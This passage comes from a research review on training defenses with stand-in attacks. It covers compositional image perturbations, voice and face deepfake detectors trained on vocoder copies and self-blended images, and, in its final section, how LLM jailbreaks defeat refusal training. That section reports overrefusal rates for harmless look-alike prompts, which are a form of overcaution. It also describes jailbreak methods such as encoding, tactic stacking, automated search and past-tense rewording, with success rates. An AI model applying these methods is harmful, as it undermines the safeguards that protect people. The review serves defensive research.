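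Tramèr and Boneh trained models on two kinds of change, then tested them against an attacker who could mix the two but had to split a fixed budget between them. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%, but mixing L∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. On handwritten digits, the second mixture lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

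They can explain the difference for linear classifiers. If the full budget cuts the margin by *a* when used on L∞ changes and by *b* when used on L1 changes, an even split cuts it by (*a* + *b*)/2, which is never more than the larger of the two. Rotations and shifts don't scale this way, because half the budget can cut the margin by more than half as much as the full budget does.

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker use every edit at up to its full allowed strength. The attack changes an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast and rotates it by up to 10 degrees. It searches for the most damaging strength of each edit and can also search for the most damaging order. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

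| Training | No attack | Worst single edit of the five | Five edits, random order | Five edits, searched order | Five edits plus L∞, searched order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 59.7 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 87.0 | 70.8 | 31.5 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Sequences, random order | 82.3 | 78.3 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| Sequences, searched order | 82.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

The L∞-trained model seems to cope well with each of the five edits, with 70.8% to 84.8% accuracy. Adding up its losses from the separate edits shows that at least 44% of the images withstand each edit on its own. But only 21.3% withstand all five edits chained together, so more than a fifth of all the images fail only when the attacker combines edits. L∞ training also made the model less accurate than an ordinary one against this chain.

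The order of the edits consistently affected how well the attacks worked. In two-step attacks on ImageNet, changing the hue and then adding L∞ noise fooled the L∞-trained model on 72.3% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 64.6% in the reverse order. The other four edits also worked better before the noise, probably because noise added last is fitted to the image the classifier receives.

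The order of the edits mattered less in training. Searching for the worst order instead of choosing one at random raised accuracy by less than one percentage point against five edits, and by three points when the attack included L∞ noise. Searching for the worst strengths seems more important. When Hsiung and colleagues generated the training sequences in advance with random strengths and orders, the best model, a larger network, had 47.5% accuracy against the five-edit chain. The same type of network reached 67.8% when training searched for the worst strengths and chose the order at random.

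Training on sequences clearly works, but these results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the sequences rather than the individual edits. Hsiung and colleagues compared their models with ones that had never trained on hue, rotation or the other three edits. They didn't include a model trained on each edit separately, which would have shown whether a defender needs to train on the combinations.

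## Can voice and face spoofing detectors learn from cheaply made fakes?

The stand-in attacks described so far imitate an attacker's actions, such as inserting objects in a file or rotating a picture. Detectors of fake voices and faces can instead train on stand-ins that imitate the small traces a forgery leaves in a recording or picture. Different forgery systems often share a final step that produces such traces. A defender can put genuine material through this step alone to make a fake that carries the traces but is otherwise almost identical to the original. A detector trained to tell the two apart should also catch forgery systems absent from its training if they use the same step, though many newer speech systems no longer do.

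### Rebuilding a genuine recording

*Text-to-speech* systems turn written words into a voice. *Voice conversion* systems make a recording of one person sound like another. Until recently, most systems of both kinds worked on a compact description of the sound, usually a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in each of about 80 frequency bands at each moment. This description leaves out details needed to produce a sound wave, so a final module called a *vocoder* fills them in. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), neural vocoders leave faint but systematic traces in the audio.

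*Copy-synthesis* uses only the vocoder. The defender reduces a genuine recording to its mel spectrogram, and the vocoder rebuilds the sound from that. The copy keeps the original's speaker, words and timing. It also lacks mistakes that the rest of a forgery system might make, such as odd intonation, so the vocoder's trace is nearly all a detector can learn from it.

Simple fakes are attractive mainly because they take less time and effort to make. More than ten organizations spent over six months building the fakes for the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark. *Spoofed Training Data for Speech Spoofing Countermeasure Can Be Efficiently Created* (Wang and Yamagishi, 2023) used copy synthesis instead, with vocoders that took less than a week to prepare. It kept the 2,580 genuine recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 training set and replaced the 22,800 fakes, which came from full synthesis systems, with 10,320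 copies, one from each of four vocoders for every genuine recording.

Their detector consists of a small classifier on top of a *front end*, a large model that turns speech into features. The front end had already learned to represent human speech by filling in hidden parts of unlabeled recordings.

The detector's accuracy depended heavily on how Wang and Yamagishi made the copies. They tested each resulting detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake clips of more than 50 celebrities and politicians. Their first vocoders worked at a higher sampling rate than the recordings, so they had to convert each recording up and then back down. The detector trained on these copies had an equal error rate of 41.1%. Vocoders that worked at the right rate but had trained on other recordings gave 36.5%. When these vocoders received extra training on the 2,580 recordings being copied, the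 rate fell to 19.5%, better than the 26.7% from training the detector on the output of the full synthesis systems. Wang and Yamagishi suspect that the mismatched vocoders left additional traces that real forgeries don't have, and that the detector learned those.

### Pairing each recording with its copy

Wang and Yamagishi then made use of the fact that every fake has a genuine twin. Each training batch contains one recording, its four copies and a slightly distorted version of all five, which makes two genuine items and eight fakes. For an item *i* and another item *p* of the same class, they add a *contrastive loss*:

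$$-\log\frac{e^{s(i,p)}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{s(i,k)}}$$

Here *s*(*i*, *k*) measures how similar the features of items *i* and *k* are, comparing them moment by moment and averaging over the recording. The loss is small when items of the same class have similar features and items of different classes don't. Since all ten items have the same speaker, words and timing, the detector can't lower the loss by using any of these.

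The table gives equal error rates in percent, so lower is better. All three detectors also trained on distorted versions of their recordings.

| Fakes used in training | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019, silence trimmed | WaveFake | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full synthesis systems | 0.2 | 9.2 | 26.4 | 16.2 |
| Copies | 3.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| Copies, paired, with contrastive loss | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

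Detectors trained on full synthesis systems do far better on ASVspoof 2019 than those trained on copies, but their error rate rises about fortyfold when silence is trimmed from the ends of the recordings. The silences in this dataset's genuine and fake recordings tend to differ in length, and a detector can use that difference without learning anything about synthetic speech. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) warns that the length of these silences is a property of the database and should not serve as a cue. Copies have the same silences as their originals, so they don't offer this shortcut. Part of their advantage over real attacks as training data therefore comes from avoiding a flaw in how the benchmark's makers collected their fakes.

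In-the-Wild is the most informative column because its fakes come from the internet. WaveFake is an easier test for these detectors because its fakes are also copies made with vocoders, some of the same types as in training. A low error rate on WaveFake is therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch fakes from full forgery systems.

The pairing contributed to the improvement. With the same loss but unpaired batches, the error rate on In-the-Wild was 9.4%. The loss did not help the detector trained on fakes from full synthesis systems, which have no matching genuine recordings.

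The trace carried over to older vocoders based on signal processing, although the detector hadn't trained on any. It carried over less well to autoregressive vocoders, which build the sound one sample at a time. Wang and Yamagishi had left these out of training because some run more than 100 times slower than real time, so the need to make fakes quickly limited which kinds the training data covered.

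Copy-synthesis also failed with detectors that lacked a pretrained front end. AASIST, an established detector, had an equal error rate of 1.5% on ASVspoof 2019 after training on full synthesis systems and 39.8% after training on the best set of copies. Wang and Yamagishi's own detector, trained without distorted recordings or the contrastive loss, had corresponding rates of 3.0% and 4.4%. The usefulness of a stand-in can therefore depend on the model. This fits the second bound of Dai and colleagues, which measures the distance between the stand-in and the real attack in the model's own features.

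### Nine thousand hours of copies

A year later, Wang and Yamagishi (2024) scaled the method up in *Can Large-Scale Vocoded Spoofed Data Improve Speech Spoofing Countermeasure*. They ran 2,360 hours of speech by 5,994 people through four vocoders, producing 9,440 hours of copies. They used these mainly to continue training the front end, still without labels showing which recordings were fake. This training took six days on four graphics processors.

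Their most accurate detector runs two versions of the front end, one from before this training and one from after, and classifies each recording by the difference between their features. A smaller detector uses a single front end trained to reproduce that difference. Both learn to tell genuine speech from fakes using the small set of copies from the first study.

| Front end | Fakes used to train the detector | ASVspoof 2019 | WaveFake | In-the-Wild | Eight test sets pooled |
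|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full synthesis systems | 0.2 | 23.8 | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| Original | Small set of copies | 3.5 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 11.1 |
| Before and after, compared | Small set of copies | 2.0 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Single, reproducing the difference | Small set of copies | 1.9 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Single, reproducing the difference | Large set of copies | 3.7 | 24.2 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
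| Two unrelated models, compared | Small set of copies | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

The last row is a control that compares two front ends trained on different collections of human speech and never on the 9,440 hours of copies. Its error rate on In-the-Wild was 4.3%, against 4.1% for the version that used the copies, so the copies made little difference there. Their benefit is clearer in the pooled column, where a single threshold has to work for all the test sets, as it would for a company that receives recordings from many places.

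Training the detector directly on the large set of copies raised the error rate on WaveFake from 1.3% to 24.2%, and Wang and Yamagishi couldn't explain why. Results on WaveFake seem unstable in general. The second row of the table repeats the best recipe from the first study, and its error rate on WaveFake rose from 2.5% to 7.3%.

### How ASVspoof reserves unseen attacks

The ASVspoof challenges, which produced several of these test sets, have held back some attacks for the final test since the first edition in 2015. According to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019), that edition used five attacks in training and added five "unknown" ones in the final test.

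An unknown attack can still belong to a familiar type, so in *Generalization of Spoofing Countermeasures*, Paul, Sahidullah and Saha (2019) used the same data to test detectors on a type of attack left out of training. With one common set of features, a detector trained on both synthesis and voice conversion had an average error rate of 0.5% on conversion. When they left conversion out of training, the rate rose to 12.8%. Leaving out synthesis raised the error on synthesis only from 6.4% to 7.3%, so training on conversion transferred to synthesis much better than the reverse.

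Nearly all the remaining error on synthesized speech came from one attack, which joins snippets of recorded speech and so doesn't need a vocoder. The detector's error rate on it was 19.1% even when the training data included synthesized speech. When Paul and colleagues used features that describe how the sound changes over time, the rate dropped to 0.9%. The attack lacked the trace a vocoder leaves but had another one that the first set of features missed.

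ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, is a harder test. It has 8 attacks for training, 8 for development and 16 for evaluation, with different speakers in each part. Earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in a studio-like chamber, while this one draws on a collection of recordings from more than 4,000 people using all kinds of equipment. The people who contributed attacks also tuned them against a set of sample detectors, and 7 of the evaluation attacks include a filter that helps the fake fool a detector or a speaker-recognition system.

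Two detectors that had done well in earlier editions, AASIST and RawNet2, had equal error rates of 29.1% and 36.0%. Among teams that could use only the official training data, the best reached 8.6%. In the open track, which also allowed outside data and pretrained models, the best team reached 2.6%. The same team had an error rate of 14.3% when using only the official data. Most of the strong entries in the open track used pretrained speech models, as Wang and Yamagishi's detector did, though some of their advantage may come from training on fakes from outside the official data.

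The winning open entry would still have failed at the threshold the organizers had fixed in advance. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above that threshold, so it would have accepted every fake. Rescaling the scores could fix this. The third-placed entry, with an equal error rate of 3.4%, worked well at the fixed threshold.

In *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the makers of a commercial detector report an equal error rate of 0.14% on the same test. They say the comparison with the challenge entries is only for context, because those teams had to follow rules about training data. Several of the evaluation attacks use public speech generators, such as XTTS, and these attacks are no longer unseen for a detector trained on output from the same generators.

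### New attacks or new recording conditions?

A detector can fail on a new dataset because the fakes are new, or because the dataset has new speakers, microphones, background noise or codecs (programs that compress sound for storage or transmission and then restore it).

One of the ASVspoof 2021 tests nearly isolates the effect of the codec, because it uses ASVspoof 2019 attacks sent over telephone connections. The error rate of Wang and Yamagishi's best 2023 detector, which was trained on copies, rose from 2.2% on the original recordings to 17.9% on the telephone versions. A detector trained on full synthesis systems had an error rate of only 3.6% on the telephone versions, but on a subset without the silences it did worse than the detector trained on copies, with 21.2% against 14.6%.

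When Wang and Yamagishi trained on the large set of copies, errors halved on recordings from two types of telephone connection. They suggest this is because the celebrity interviews used to make the copies had already passed through similar codecs. The same training made results on WaveFake much worse, so a detector can improve on new recording conditions while getting worse at catching new fakes.

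*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found that a detector did poorly on ASVspoof 5 because it rejected genuine recordings that codecs had compressed, sometimes severely. Its accuracy was near-perfect on every attack, which is consistent with it mistaking compression for forgery. Adding noise, echoes and other distortions to the training data brought its error rate below 5.6%, the best result for a single model in the challenge. Adding the most difficult codec had little effect.

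Testing the detector separately on genuine recordings is a simple way to diagnose such failures. If it rejects genuine speech from a new source, training on better fakes probably won't fix the problem on its own.

Tests on real deepfakes usually differ from the training data in many ways at once. Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains audio from social media in more than 50 languages, often with background noise. In *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that the smaller detector from Wang and Yamagishi's second study had an error rate of 43% on it, compared with 6.1% on In-the-Wild. They trained their own models on 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of fake or processed speech, including copies and fully synthesized speech. Their best error rates were 1.2% on In-the-Wild and about 26% on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

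Further training on part of Deepfake-Eval-2024 lowered the error rate to 11.9% for four-second clips and 8.3% for 50-second clips. The older detector's error rate fell from 43% to 15.4%. Because this training introduced the new fakes and the new recording conditions together, the improvement doesn't show which had caused the errors.

### Fakes without a vocoder

Many recent speech generators treat speech as a language, as *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes, and don't use a mel spectrogram or a conventional vocoder. A *neural codec* compresses sound into a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a fixed list. A language model generates a new sequence of tokens for the text to be spoken, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound.

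Codec-based speech generators also share a final step, the decoder, so a defender can try copy-synthesis again with codecs in place of vocoders. In *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on genuine speech that 31 neural codecs had compressed and rebuilt. They then tested the detectors on clips from the demonstration pages of codec-based speech generators, first 17 and then another 40.

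| Training | ASVspoof 2019 | 17 generators | 40 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full synthesis systems from ASVspoof 2019 | 0.1 | 18.9 | 32.1 |
| Codec copies, balanced by type of decoder | 1.5 | 11.9 | 27.1 |
| Ge and colleagues' front end, no further training | 0.1 | 4.0 | 22.2 |
| The same, then codec copies with random feature shifts | 0.1 | 3.0 | 21.8 |

Codec copies cut errors on the first set by more than a third, but the choice of copies mattered. When Chen and colleagues balanced them by how the codecs form their tokens instead of by decoder, the error rate on that set was 21.9%, worse than without codec copies. The biggest improvement came from the front end already trained on a wide range of fakes, including some codec copies. The random feature shifts in the last row, meant to stop the detector from relying on the exact signature of the training codecs, made only a small difference.

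The gap between the two test sets is large, although both contain only unseen, codec-based generators. Chen and colleagues suspect that longer clips in the second set and differences in speech and acoustics partly explain it, but they haven't tested this. Sharing the same general kind of final step evidently doesn't guarantee transfer.

*What Survives the Codec Shift* (Xu, 2026) gives a cleaner measurement by leaving a single codec out of training. Four recent detectors were trained on six vocoder-based systems and six codecs, then tested on a seventh codec. Their equal error rates were between 15.7% and 28.2%, but they missed 70% to 79% of the fakes when the threshold was set in advance on familiar attacks.

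Xu's remedy uses a program designed to separate singing from its accompaniment to remove the voice from each recording, then gives the detector 127 statistics about what remains. This lowered the equal error rate on the unseen codec to 6.1% and the share of missed fakes to 27.9%, compared with 68.7% missed by an otherwise identical detector without the statistics. The remaining audio contains background sound, leftover speech and flaws introduced by the separation program, and Xu has not yet determined which of these reveals the fakes. Xu tested the method on only one unseen codec, so it may not work as well on others.

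In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) also found that detectors that worked against one generator could fail against another, especially a generator built on a language model. They made 12,000 clips with three recent generators for the comparison. They also report near-perfect results for a detector from their own company, UncovAI, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

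Neural codecs create a further difficulty that vocoders did not, because people also use them to compress genuine speech. ASVspoof 5 includes genuine recordings compressed with the neural codec EnCodec, and these carry the same decoder trace as codec copies. In their 2026 review of the challenge, Wang and colleagues report that neural compression made detectors less accurate. If phone and messaging services adopt these codecs widely, the trace will show only that a codec processed the speech, and detectors will need other evidence of forgery.

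### Seams in fake faces

Face-spoofing detectors can learn from the same kind of stand-in. A typical face-swapping program generates a new face, pastes it into an existing photograph or video frame, and smooths the edge. The face and the area around it differ slightly in noise, color and sharpness because they come from different images. Programs that generate faces in quite different ways can all leave these differences.

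Face X-ray, which Li, Bao and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a network to find the seam. If *F* is the picture that supplies the face and *B* the one that supplies the background, the blended picture at each pixel is

$$I = M F + (1-M)B .$$

The mask *M* is 1 inside the pasted face, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along the smoothed edge. The network learns to draw a map of 4*M*(1 − *M*), which is 0 where a pixel comes entirely from one picture and 1 where the two contribute equally. The map shows a bright outline for a swapped face and is blank for a genuine photograph.

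Li and colleagues make their training fakes without a face generator. They take two real photographs of different people whose faces have similar shapes and positions, match the colors, and blend one face into the other picture.

Self-blended images, which Shiohara and Yamasaki introduced in 2022, need only one photograph:

1. Make two copies of a genuine photograph.
2. Change the color, brightness or sharpness of one copy slightly.
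3. Resize and shift the copy that will supply the face by a small amount, so that its features don't line up perfectly.
4. Draw a mask around the face, distort its outline at random and blur its edge.
5. Blend the two copies through the mask.

The result shows the same person with the same expression, and the only signs of forgery are the seam and a slight mismatch between the face and its surroundings. Blends of two different people often have cruder flaws, which a detector can find without learning to detect subtle ones. As with copied speech, fakes that resemble their originals more closely are better training examples.

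Both methods transferred well to unfamiliar datasets. One common test uses the preview version of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a large collection of face-swap videos. The usual score is the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so guessing gives 50%. An ordinary network trained on deepfakes from another dataset, FaceForensics++, scored about 49%. Face X-ray scored about 71% after training only on blended photographs and 81% after training on the FaceForensics++ deepfakes as well. Shiohara and Yamasaki's detector scored about 86% without training on any deepfakes.

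That detector also scored about 93% on Celeb-DF, a set of celebrity face swaps, but only 72% on the full Deepfake Detection Challenge, where many videos have added compression and visual effects. Li and colleagues found that Face X-ray also performs worse at low resolution. Seams are fine details, so heavy compression can remove them even if the forger's method hasn't changed.

A detector that looks for seams should also do worse when a generator creates the whole picture, including the face. In the formula for Face X-ray, *M* is then 1 everywhere, so the correct map is blank, as it is for a genuine photograph. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail on such images, and Shiohara and Yamasaki list them as a limitation of their own method. A detector might still catch some of these images by other flaws, but it isn't trained to look for those flaws.

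How the forger uses an image generator matters more than the generator's age. Pasting a generated face into an existing video leaves a seam, while generating the entire frame does not, whether the generator is old or new.

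## Does safety training on known jailbreak techniques stop new ones?

Jailbreaks include polite questions, stories, computer code and strings of nonsense, and they need only share a request that the model should refuse. Unlike many forged voices and faces, they have no shared final step that leaves a common trace.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. The attacker can type into the chat but can't change the model or edit the conversation's history. The usual defense is *refusal training*, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. They can't include every wording of every harmful request, so they rely on the model to generalize from the examples.

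### Why refusal training fails

Wei and colleagues propose two causes, one of which is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two aims. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such a phrase. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a simple greeting, the attack stopped working on GPT-4.

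The other cause is *mismatched generalization*. A model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it can understand kinds of input that it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read requests in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits, and answered some that they refused in plain English.

More training examples can help with mismatched generalization, since the defender can add encoded requests. It is less clear that they would fix competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. Wei and colleagues also warn that larger models may be harder to protect if they gain abilities faster than safety training covers them. Their new attacks, which exploited both causes, worked on all 32 requests taken from the two developers' own safety tests.

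### Breaking jailbreaks into parts

If Dabas and colleagues are right that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques, a defender could collect the techniques and train on combinations of them.

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) represents each jailbreak as a short program. Each step changes the text, for example by encoding it, translating it or wrapping it in a role-play, and passes the result to the next step. To find new attacks, the system gives a language model 15 example programs and has it generate 20 more. It tests each new program on five harmful requests and adds the better programs to its pool of examples. This produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40% against the model they targeted.

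Programs with more steps generally succeeded more often, which fits the idea that the effects of separate techniques add up, as they do with edits to a PDF. But the search kept building on whatever had worked, so the longer programs may also have been more refined. The success rates are rough because they are based on five requests per attack and an automated grader that agreed with human judgment 78% of the time.

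The choice of primitives mattered a lot. With primitives that people had designed for jailbreaking, the 20 best attacks on GPT-4o averaged over 80% success by the tenth round. When the programs could use only two general-purpose primitives, which can express the same attacks, the average was below 70% even after 80 rounds. The search also found Morse code and Pig Latin, which were not among its starting examples, so a list of known primitives doesn't limit an attacker who can write new ones.

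Doumbouya and colleagues measured how well attacks worked but didn't train a defense. The attacks that worked best on one model were rarely as effective against the others, which is a reason for defenders to be careful about training on attacks tuned to a different model.

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected jailbreak tactics from real users. They searched two public logs of chatbot conversations for prompts that a moderation tool had flagged and that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, and found about 16,850. They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 label the tactics in every prompt and describe any new ones. Merging similar descriptions left 5,688 tactics, probably divided much more finely than those in Dabas and colleagues' catalog.

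WildTeaming creates new attacks by having a language model rewrite a plain harmful request using several randomly chosen tactics, then filtering out rewrites that have drifted off topic or become harmless. Jiang and colleagues compared it with PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising a request in response to the target's answers. The two methods were about equally good at finding one successful attack on the open model Vicuna. But when the goal was to find between one and five different attacks in 30 tries, WildTeaming succeeded 88% of the time on average, compared with 60% for PAIR. WildTeaming is therefore more useful for producing training data, which benefits from varied attacks.

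### Do real attackers combine techniques?

The user-written prompts in Jiang and colleagues' collection contain about six tactics each, while prompts in three public safety-training datasets contain about two. The count is approximate because GPT-4 labeled the tactics, and something as small as a disclaimer can count as one. The filter may also have raised the average by removing simple prompts that failed.

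Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about skilled attackers in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some came from Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and others from government AI safety institutes or published work. The jailbreaks range from single mechanisms to combinations of several strategies, and 19 use ciphers to disguise the input or output.

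The catalog sorts the jailbreaks by six mechanisms, such as encoding, persona manipulation and prompt injection. By this classification, 17 of the 28 combine at least two mechanisms, and five of those combine three. Fourteen of the 20 bug bounty and red-team attacks combine mechanisms, compared with three of the eight published ones. Researchers who train only on published attacks may therefore see fewer combinations than real attackers use.

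Zhu and colleagues chose these 28 jailbreaks for broad coverage, so the proportions don't measure how common each type is in use. Most of the jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current safety classifiers. The strongest, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, uses only a prefix found by automated search, so an attacker doesn't always need to combine techniques.

The catalog's categories are broad. For example, its encoding category includes both a cipher that turns letters into chess moves and one that turns them into animal names. A defender who had trained a model on Base64 could mark encoding as covered without knowing whether the model would refuse a request written as chess moves.

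Stacking jailbreak techniques used to make a model's answers worse, because the model also had to decode a complicated prompt. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect with harmless biology questions. Jailbreaks that added more text generally lowered accuracy more. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Defenders therefore can't rely on a jailbreak's complexity to ruin the answers.

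*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that combining jailbreak techniques can produce prompts that safety training doesn't cover, and tests this with compound attacks.

### Training on recombined tactics

Jiang and colleagues used their method to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions that use two to seven tactics, and harmless prompts that resemble each kind. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different parts of this set, together with general instruction data with refusals removed.

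In the table, the first three results columns show attack success rates in percent. The last column shows the percentage of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks that the model refused. Lower is better in every column.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | Recombined tactics | Jailbreaks from another collection | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
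| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Plain requests and jailbreaks, harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

The model trained on plain harmful requests learned to refuse them but still answered more than half of the jailbreaks. The model trained only on jailbreaks still answered a fifth of plain harmful requests, so training on a complicated attack doesn't automatically protect against the simple request inside it.

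The test prompts behind the 1.7% in the last row came from the same generator as the training data, so they are new prompts and combinations made from known tactics. The 14.0% is a better guide to new attacks because people wrote those jailbreaks independently, though they probably share some tactics with the training set. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on existing public safety data that included jailbreaks from the human-written collection. That model did worse on the collection, at 27.3%, and they suspect the quality of the responses in the public data is the reason.

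The harmless look-alikes stop the model from refusing too much, as intended. Without them, it refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. They also seem to help against unfamiliar attacks, since adding them cut the other collection's success rate from 36.7% to 14.0%. This is probably because a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can learn to refuse prompts based on the style of the generator that wrote them. When harmless prompts have the same style, the model has to tell the two apart by what they request. Pairing genuine recordings with their copies helped voice detectors in a similar way.

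### A simple rewording

A new attack can be simple. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each as a question about how people did it in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them got a harmful answer.

With GPT-4 as the grader, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for reworded requests, and a single rewording was enough 57% of the time. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. A stricter grader gave lower rates, including 65% for GPT-4o, but the same pattern. These models are now old, so the figures show how refusal training generalized in 2024, not how today's models would do.

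One of the models, R2D2, had been adversarially trained against GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. Rewording requests raised the attack success rate against R2D2 from 23% to 98%. Training against GCG evidently gave no useful protection against rewording, which is much easier to carry out.

The same pattern appears across generations of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o is much better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at resisting GCG, a known attack, but somewhat worse at resisting a change of tense. According to the stricter grader, GCG strings made for another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Changing the tense worked on 47% and 65%, respectively.

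Once researchers knew about the gap, they could easily close it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, and to zero when they made up 5%. But the model also refused more borderline harmless requests. The share it refused rose from 3% to 6% when refusals were 2% of the data, 22% when they were 5%, and 61% when they were 30%.

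This shows that a model can learn to refuse new instances of a known technique. The fine-tuned models weren't tested on other rewordings, so we don't know whether the training helped against anything besides the past tense. Even rewording requests in the future tense gave different results on the original models, working on 61% of requests to GPT-4o but only 5% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Refusal training in English tends to carry over to other languages, so its failure to carry over between tenses is surprising. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model's internal representations of the same idea are similar in two languages but have to differ between tenses. If so, people can't reliably predict where the training will carry over from how similar two prompts seem to them. Dai and colleagues' theory would also suggest this.

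### Training without any jailbreaks

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *AttentionSwitch* that a model may not need training on jailbreak techniques at all. Their defense leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns when to strengthen or weaken the output of individual attention heads, the components that pass information between words. It adjusts a fifth of these heads and trains on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

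The main version divides its harmful prompts equally among plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. Other versions each use only one kind. Obidov and colleagues tested each version on five models with 2,115 new harmful prompts, divided equally among nine attack types. The table gives averages over the five models, in percent.

| Harmful training prompts | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
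|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| Plain requests only | 96.4 | 98.5 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3 | 97.0 | 11.1 |
| GCG only | 97.2 | 98.0 | 11.4 |
| All three | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 |
| All three, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.1 | 24.6 | 81.6 |

Training on plain harmful requests gave 96.44% rejection, almost the same as the 96.58% from training on all three. This suggests that defenders can train on harmful content alone, without including any attack technique. If this holds more widely, it would help defenders, because listing what a model shouldn't help with is much easier than listing every way someone might ask.

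The last row shows why a rejection rate alone isn't enough to judge a defense. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples led to about as many rejections of harmful prompts as AttentionSwitch, but also to refusals of nearly everything else. When trained on plain requests, AttentionSwitch raised refusals of harmless look-alikes, such as a question about shooting a goal in football, by less than two percentage points.

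The nine attack types are less varied than the average makes them look, because six are strings found by automated search. The undefended models already rejected most of those, so the other three types are more informative. Training on plain requests raised the average rejection rate from 57% to 94% for human-written jailbreaks and from 49% to 94% for PAIR, although the training data included neither technique.

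In contrast, Jiang and colleagues' model still answered 57.5% of jailbreaks after training on plain requests. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues taught refusal to a base model, while Obidov and colleagues began with chat models that already refused most harmful prompts and used those models' own refusals as training targets. A few plain requests may be enough to strengthen an existing connection between harmful content and refusal, but not to create one.

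The tests also used different kinds of attack. Jiang and colleagues' jailbreaks stack several tactics, while most of Zhu and colleagues' use ciphers, which AttentionSwitch's nine attack types don't test separately. The past-tense study is another reason for caution, because its models refused nearly all the plain requests but still failed when the wording changed. Researchers could settle this by training the same chat model with and without jailbreaks in its training data, then testing both versions on ciphers, changes of tense and stacked tactics.

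### Other ways to train on content

A defender can also focus on the harmful answer, which has to contain much the same information however the attacker asks for it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think rejecting harmful outputs is easier than patching every input that might lead to them.

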